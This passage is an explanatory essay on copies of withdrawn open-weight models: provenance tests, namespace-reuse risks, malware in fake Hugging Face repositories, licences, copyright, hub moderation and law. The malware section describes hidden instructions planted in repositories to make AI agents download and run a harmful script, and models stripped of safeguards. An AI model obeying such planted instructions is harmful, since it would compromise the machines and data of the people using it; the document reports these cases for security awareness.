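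Other tests have a smaller margin for error. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 fixed questions and compares the model's candidate words shortly before it answers. Models compressed to 8 bits scored 0.92 for similarity to the original, and 4-bit models scored 0.82 to 0.85. However, two different models in the reference set scored 0.81, so a cut-off low enough to catch every 4-bit copy would only just exclude them.

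Wu and colleagues also found that models trained separately on identical data scored higher (0.48) than models fine-tuned from the same base model (0.39). Adjusting for differences in vocabulary nearly removed the gap. A host using this test could still mistake a replica for a derivative of the withdrawn model if the replica was trained from scratch on the same public data.

### Comparing answers

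Someone who suspects that a company's online service runs a withdrawn model usually cannot inspect the weights and has to rely on the service's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that tests using the weights are much more reliable. A hub has the files, so it is better placed than most outsiders to identify a copy.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same unfinished pieces of text and count how often both choose the same next word. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also compare the suspect with several of those. Suppose it agrees with the withdrawn model on 520 of 1,000 texts, and with the most similar unrelated model on 430. A standard statistical test divides this difference by the amount of random variation we would expect:

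z = (0.52 − 0.43) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1000) ≈ 4.0

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 100,000. With only 100 texts and the same proportions, z would be about 1.3, and chance would produce such a difference about one time in ten.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models, none with more than four billion weights. They identified 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models they flagged were derivatives. They warn that two independently developed models may give similar answers because both do the same specialised job, such as medical diagnosis. Extensive retraining can also make a derivative look unrelated.

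*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies copies of a model by their shared mistakes, because unrelated models can easily reach the same right answer independently. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give. In one example, a derivative of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so for only 10.

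They tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. The derivatives included models made by fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They detected 87.8% of the related pairs, using a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

Four older methods detected only 7–19% of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. They included Nikolić and colleagues' method and the one from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which had reported detecting 64 of 70 merged versions of Llama 3 8B. Much of the gap arose because Zhang and colleagues often questioned the original model in plain text but its derivatives in a chat format. When they used plain text for both, the best older method detected 82% and theirs 90%. A published error rate may therefore not apply to a host that asks questions differently.

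Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that nobody has deliberately hidden a model's origin. Detection rates would probably be lower if somebody had. All these results also come from language models, but the Civitai re-uploads are image models, many of them small add-ons.

### Searching a whole hub

A test as accurate as Zhang and colleagues', with a 1% rate of false alarms, would wrongly flag about 20,000 unrelated models on Hugging Face, which has more than two million models. If a withdrawn model had 100 derivatives there, the test would find about 88 of them, and fewer than one in 200 of the flagged models would be real derivatives. Each check takes about 38 seconds, so a single machine would need almost two and a half years to test two million models.

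A host can do much better by first narrowing the search to models that have the same design as the withdrawn one, or whose documentation lists it as their parent, and then comparing the weights. Someone should still review the matches, because a false match could lead the host to remove a person's own work. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing enforcement on their scores alone, and recommend also considering licences and development records.

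The original developer's training records could help reduce false alarms. Developers normally shuffle the training examples, and a model tends to retain stronger traces of those it saw later. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model's output is statistically independent of the original model's training run, with a provable limit on the rate of false alarms. If the evidence were strong enough to set that limit at one in a million, a search of two million models would produce about two false alarms. The test requires the training records, so a developer who deletes them along with the model makes its copies harder to identify.

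### Deleted account names

Withdrawing a model can also put people at risk who never look for a copy. Programs fetch a model from Hugging Face using an address made up of an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, explain that anyone can register the name of an account that its owner has deleted. The new owner can then upload a different model at the old address, and any program still using that address will fetch it.

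Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which run models for customers. Both services still offered some models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing code that gave them access to the machines running the models. They later removed the code, and reported no criminal use of the technique. Google now checks daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, but the researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that use addresses a stranger could claim.

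A developer may transfer a model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working. If a stranger registers the old name, the redirection stops and those programs download the stranger's file instead. Users notice no interruption, so they don't get the warning they would have had if their programs had stopped working when the account disappeared.

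This risk applies to withdrawn models only if the whole account is gone, so a developer can avoid it by deleting the model and keeping the account. Volunteers' accounts can create the same risk. For example, a stranger may be able to claim the addresses of all 936 compressed models in the account that disappeared from Hugging Face, if its owner deleted the account and the hub still releases old names.

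Saraf and Balassiano advise users to keep their own copy of a model or to specify the exact version they want. A version's identifier depends on its contents, as a hash does. If a stranger takes over the model's address and uploads a new file, a program that specifies the old identifier won't accept it.

### Malware in unofficial files

In May 2026, somebody using the account name Open-OSS uploaded a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours and collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. Windows users who ran the program supplied with it installed malware that stole data from their browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the page.

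Much of this popularity was probably fake. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the malware, described the downloads as "likely artificially inflated" in an early version of *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). It also found that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns. Anyone who chose a copy by its download count could easily have picked this one.

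OpenAI had not withdrawn the real Privacy Filter, which it had released only in April (The Hacker News, 2026), so a careful user could look for the official page. Users of a withdrawn model may have no such page.

In November 2026, a security specialist named Düzgün reported finding malicious content in five Hugging Face repositories after examining 3.27 million. People had downloaded the five 2,428 times in total, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which does not mention any withdrawn models among them. Five repositories are a tiny share of the hub, but a scan can reveal only the malware it is able to detect.

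In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers added a malicious program to the end of the model file, after the weights. The model otherwise worked normally, but hidden instructions made it begin each answer with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. In three other repositories, hidden instructions were meant to make AI agents download and run a harmful script themselves.

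A fingerprint cannot establish whether a file is safe. Tests that tolerate changes to a model may still recognise it after somebody has added malware to the file, and a test that checks only the weights would miss the malware. Comparing a hash of the whole file with the original's hash would reveal the addition.

Compressed copies are harder to check because their hashes never match the original's. In January 2026, Hugging Face had more than 180,000 compressed models, many of which third parties had redistributed, according to the security company Pillar Security. Unless the developer published hashes for its own compressed versions, a user has to trust whoever made the copy. A user with a powerful enough computer would be safer compressing an original that matches the developer's hash.

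### Whether a developer should leave hashes behind

A developer could replace a withdrawn model's page with a notice that gives the date, the reason and the hash of each file. Users could then recognise an altered copy, and a researcher could show that she had tested the real model. Hosts could use the same hashes to find exact copies. The notice should stay on the developer's own site, because anyone who supplies both a file and its hash can make them match. A match shows only that nobody has changed the file since the developer published it. For example, an authentic copy of WizardLM-2 is still a model that Microsoft's researchers released without the required safety test.

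People who want to misuse the model could also use the hashes to confirm which unofficial copies are genuine. If an archive lets users search by hash, as the Civitai archivists' site does, a published hash can also lead them directly to a copy.

Keeping the hashes secret gives little protection if the model was popular, because anyone who saved the original can calculate and post them on a forum. A public notice therefore makes sense for a general model withdrawn over a missed test, but not for one made to produce sexual pictures of a particular woman. Hosts can instead share that model's hash privately, much as Invoke uses Thorn's list to block models linked to child abuse images.

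## Who can have a copy removed

Someone who finds a copy of a withdrawn model usually has no right to delete it. Most developers of open-weight models give everyone permission to keep and share the weights, and that permission normally remains valid after the model is withdrawn. The company hosting a copy can delete it for almost any reason, but only from its own site. Governments can force people to delete files, but few laws make a model illegal just because its developer withdrew it.

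### What the licence allows

A licence sets out what other people may do with published weights. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence and WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2, the successor to the leaked LLaMA.

| Licence | Can the developer end it? | Who may share copies? |
|---|---|---|
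| MIT | No mention of ending it | "any person obtaining a copy", if the copyright notice stays with it |
| Apache 2.0 | No: "perpetual" and "irrevocable" | Anyone who includes the licence and marks changed files |
| OpenRAIL-M | No: "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but users must make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version" | Anyone who passes on its list of forbidden uses |
| Llama 2 | Only if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then "delete and cease use" | Anyone who passes on the agreement |

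Microsoft cannot take back the permission it gave for WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0. Someone who gets the model from a mirror has the same permission as someone who downloaded it from Microsoft. The company might argue that its researchers had no authority to release the model, because they skipped the required safety review. But courts often hold a company to what its employees appeared to have authority to do, and Microsoft is not known to have tried this argument.

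The MIT licence leaves more room for dispute because it does not contain the word "irrevocable". Some lawyers think a developer can cancel a free permission that it never promised to keep open. Others reply that a court would not let the developer cancel it, because people have built products in reliance on it. Even if the developer won that argument, it would have to tell each holder that the permission had ended, and it does not know who the holders are.

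The OpenRAIL-M licence comes closest to allowing a recall for safety reasons, because it has a clause requiring users to make a reasonable effort to switch to the latest version. Runway could have relied on this clause if it had published a repaired version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it deleted the model without naming a replacement under the clause. The licence also forbids some uses, including exploiting children and harassing people, but this gives the developer a complaint only against people who misuse the model.

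Meta has a similar power over Llama 2. If someone uses the model for fraud, which Meta's rules forbid, Meta can end their licence and require them to delete their copy. A company that has followed the terms can keep using the model even if Meta discovers that it is dangerous.

Developers can sometimes object to how a copy is shared. A volunteer who re-uploads a model without its licence text has broken the conditions for sharing it, and the developer could ask the host to remove the copy. The volunteer can fix this by adding the licence text.

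A developer who makes a repository public on Hugging Face also agrees, under the hub's *Terms of Service* (2022), to give every other user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy and distribute its contents through the hub's services. If the upload carries a customary licence, that licence is meant to keep applying, so the hub's rule probably matters most for models uploaded with no licence. When a developer closes its account, Hugging Face promises to try to delete the developer's repositories within 90 days, but not the copies that other users have made.

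### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence binds only those who agree to it, and someone who obtains a leaked file may never have done so. To act against that person, the developer needs a right it can enforce against everyone. Copyright is the obvious candidate, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

American copyright law requires a human author and some creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn copyright protection. Spending $50 million on training therefore does not make the resulting numbers a creative work.

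The best argument for protection is that people make creative choices when they select the data, design the network and decide what kind of answers to reward. The law also protects computer programs, and weights resemble a program in that a computer uses them to produce a result.

The argument against copyright in a model's weights is that nobody chooses them individually. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model makes fewer errors, and a second run from a different random start gives different numbers. The developer's choices may be creative, but I doubt that the numbers express them the way a novel's words express its author's choices. For a model trained by a standard method, this seems to me the stronger argument, though no court has settled the question.

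Other rights have gaps too. Britain's 1988 copyright act covers works that a computer generates without a human author, but it was not written with neural networks in mind. The European Union protects some databases because of the money spent on them, but its top court does not count money spent on creating the data rather than collecting it, and training creates the weights. Intruders reached unfinished models belonging to customers of Fireworks AI, and trade-secret law could help those customers. It would help much less after a model is published, because a file that anyone can download is no longer a secret.

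Whether copyright protects a model's weights makes little practical difference if the model is under a permissive licence. People either already have the developer's permission to share the weights or never needed it.

### What Meta's notices achieved

Meta was in a better position with LLaMA, because it had never allowed outsiders to distribute the weights. Hugging Face and GitHub complied with its takedown requests in March 2023, although Meta relied on a doubtful copyright in the weights and the program GitHub removed only downloaded them from elsewhere.

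The hosts' cooperation is weak evidence that Meta's claim was sound. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US host that promptly removes material after a valid notice generally doesn't have to pay damages for its users' infringement. Refusing means taking a legal risk for a stranger's benefit, so a host has good reason to comply even when it doubts the claim.

The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' rules, Hugging Face checks the counter-notice and informs the person who complained, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. A developer with a weak copyright claim may therefore get a copy removed easily at first, but then have to decide within that time whether to defend the claim in court.

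Meta's notices never led to a ruling on who owns LLaMA's weights. They were useful mainly for getting two large American companies to act quickly.

### Claims by other people

Some people have better legal grounds for having a model removed than its developer. A photographer or songwriter may claim that the weights contain copies of her work, and the developer's licence cannot give away her rights.

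Courts have disagreed about such claims. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store them. The same month, in a case that the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court ruled that memorised song lyrics were copies inside the model. The facts differ, since OpenAI's model reproduced the lyrics nearly word for word. But if the Munich view prevails, a songwriter could ask each site hosting a model that has memorised their lyrics to remove it.

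European privacy law gives a person depicted by a model a more direct claim. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gave examples of models that count as personal data, including one trained on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. The same reasoning should apply to an image model made to depict one woman. She could then ask the uploader to erase it, and regulators can order the deletion of a model unlawfully made from personal data.

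This claim applies to third-party copies because it does not depend on who made the model. It may be hard to enforce if the uploader is anonymous or lives outside Europe. Privacy law also exempts purely personal activity at home, and this exemption may cover someone who keeps the file without sharing it.

### What a hub can remove

A hub can remove a model without a court order. Hugging Face's terms of service allow it to remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and to close an account with or without a reason. US law protects hosts from most lawsuits over what their users upload, and over good-faith decisions to take it down. The main exceptions concern federal crimes and intellectual property. Outside those areas, an American hub can usually choose whether to keep a model, so its own policy matters more than the law.

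Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value, covering both what users see and how models represent people. It also says the company prefers uploaders and critics to settle disputes in public discussion, and that staff intervene "only when necessary". This can work when an uploader has made an honest mistake, but it is poorly suited to a model whose uploader wants it to do what the critics object to.

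The policy now contains more specific rules. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and on attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can also act against unlisted kinds of content if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. The company therefore has all the power it needs over copies on its own site, but it has used that power unevenly.

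### GPT-4chan and the singing presidents

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher put GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had trained the model on posts from a 4chan board, and he also let it post there without revealing that it was a machine. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he had done.

Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. Unusually, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the argument on the model's discussion page. The company had not yet written its 2023 policy, so the case shows that a hub can act on its own judgement when a model attracts enough attention, although a chief executive cannot step in personally for each of two million models.

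404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that in late 2023 Hugging Face had removed several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing, but still hosted models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, then the US president. A Hugging Face co-founder said one of the Xi models was removed because making models for "political purposes" broke the underlying software's terms, and impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules.

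Both reasons seem to apply to Biden as well. The timing also raised suspicion, because Hugging Face had confirmed only weeks earlier that China had blocked its site. But the difference in treatment does not prove that the company was trying to please the Chinese government. A hub that acts mainly on complaints will remove whatever people complain about, and perhaps nobody had complained about the Biden models. Under either explanation, someone who wants a copy removed can't rely on a written rule, because the result depends on who notices the model and how much they matter to the company.

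The same unevenness appears with sexual deepfakes, which the policy forbids. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user with more than a dozen tools for making nude pictures of politicians and other public figures. Most of the accounts from Transformer's investigation a year earlier still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. A month later, AI Forensics found that most of the models it investigated on the hub would generate non-consensual deepfakes, according to Engadget.

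### Models with their safeguards removed

Models that can help with cyberattacks are harder to judge, because the same model may help someone test their own computers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. This count would miss any model whose uploader did not use those tags.

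In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts advertised models for attacks. One model's makers claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought, did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

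The policy's word "designed" may explain some of this. A model that answers every question has many uses, and removing its safeguards does not show that anyone designed it for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On that view, a model falls under the rule because of the label "offensive cyber".

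Uploaders can easily avoid a rule that depends on labels by renaming a model without changing its weights. The rule still has some value if casual misusers search for models by their advertised purpose. But the label cannot explain Hugging Face's decisions here, because the company left up other models with similar labels.

Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, gave Stokel-Walker a different argument. He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought that offering the finished models to everyone raised a separate problem. This is again the argument from effort, which does not require proof that anybody designed the model for an attack. It would justify a broader rule, under which a hub would remove altered versions of any model that is dangerous enough without its safeguards.

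Such a rule would need a test of how dangerous each model is. It could reasonably cover GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic research in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. By contrast, a small, weak model without safeguards might add almost nothing to what people can already find.

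### The European Commission's power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. If a provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

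The Commission's power under Article 93 applies to the provider, meaning roughly whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Neither a volunteer who re-uploads an unchanged copy nor the hub that hosts it has developed the model, so Article 93 does not appear to let the Commission order either of them to delete the copy. The Commission could still press the developer to ask hosts to remove copies.

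People who alter a model can become providers themselves. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who makes the most worrying version of a withdrawn model is likely to fall outside the power.

Under a different European law, the Digital Services Act, hosts must let people report illegal content, and they risk liability if they know about it and leave it up. National authorities can also order them to act. These rules apply only to content that is illegal under some other law. A model made to produce child abuse images may well be illegal, but a chat model is not illegal just because it has not passed a safety test.

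### Britain's offence

Britain has taken a more direct approach to AI generators of child abuse images. In February 2025, the government introduced an offence in its Crime and Policing Bill that covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator that was made or adapted to produce such images. The maximum sentence is five years.

Unlike the other powers discussed here, this one bans possession. The ban covers a file on a private disk even after every public copy has gone, and it gives the holder a strong reason to delete the file. It applies regardless of who developed the model or what licence came with it.

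However, the offence does not cover a general image generator that nobody adapted for abuse, even if it can produce abuse images. This excludes many of the models Thorn wants hosts to remove. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, had abuse images in its training data, but its developers did not make it to produce such images.

The government later used the same bill to ban distributing tools that make nude pictures of people without their consent. In June 2026, Transformer reported that this ban had passed into law but had not yet been implemented. Different parts of a British act can take effect on different dates, so the offence on child abuse generators may or may not have been in force by then.

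Australia's online safety standards, in force since December 2024, also apply directly to platforms that distribute models. Hugging Face's policy now requires uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and ConductAtlas lists this as a rule for Australian users. A country can thus influence what a foreign hub hosts worldwide if the hub would rather change its rules than lose users there.

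### The United States

No general US law requires hosts to remove a model that its developer has withdrawn. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers the images but not the model that made them. Transformer noted that the United States had not explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images.

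State laws on advanced AI target developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither gives anyone the power to remove copies that other people hold.

California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But the duty covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control, so downloaded copies were exempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The "kill switch" that lawmakers proposed in 2026 would also be hard to apply to open weights, because anyone who can change the model or its code can look for the switch and remove it.

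The export controls that took Fable 5 offline would be hard to use against a published model, because US export rules generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. A court might also treat an order to delete weights from every American site as a restriction on speech, since some US courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code. It is unclear whether weights would get the same protection.

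The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has made companies destroy models built from data they had misused. In 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on its customers. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and direct third parties to do the same. Directing third parties works when the company knows who they are and has contracts with them. Such an order would help somewhat with the hospital model trained on patient records if the hospitals had given it only to a few partners, but very little if they had posted it on a hub.

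### An example

Suppose an American company publishes a chat model under the MIT licence. Three weeks later, the company finds that the model is unusually good at writing malicious code and deletes it. A volunteer in Canada uploads a saved copy to a small hub in Japan.

| Who might act | Possible ground | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Copyright or trademark | Little against the file, though it might stop the page from posing as official |
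| The Japanese hub | Its own terms | Immediate removal from its site |
| The US government | Its authority over the developer | No direct control of the Japanese copy |
| The European Commission | Article 93, if the developer had offered the model in the EU | Pressure on the developer, which has already withdrawn it |
| The Japanese government | A Japanese law that the copy breaks | An order to the hub, if there is such a law |

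The volunteer is probably doing nothing wrong. The licence lets him share the file, and the developer's change of mind does not make sharing it a crime. If he used the file to attack someone's computer, the police could prosecute him, but other people would not have to delete their copies.

The developer's best option is to write to the hub, describing what the tests found and supplying the hashes of the files so that staff can confirm which model it is. The hub may decide that the model is too dangerous to keep, or it may reply that similar models are widely available. If it refuses, the developer has no obvious way to compel it to remove the copy.

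The position would change if the model made sexual pictures of a woman living in France. She could bring a privacy claim against the uploader, and the MIT licence would be no defence, though enforcing the claim in Canada or Japan might be slow and expensive. If someone had adapted the model to generate child abuse images, a person in Britain who downloaded it could commit an offence by keeping it once the British law was in force.
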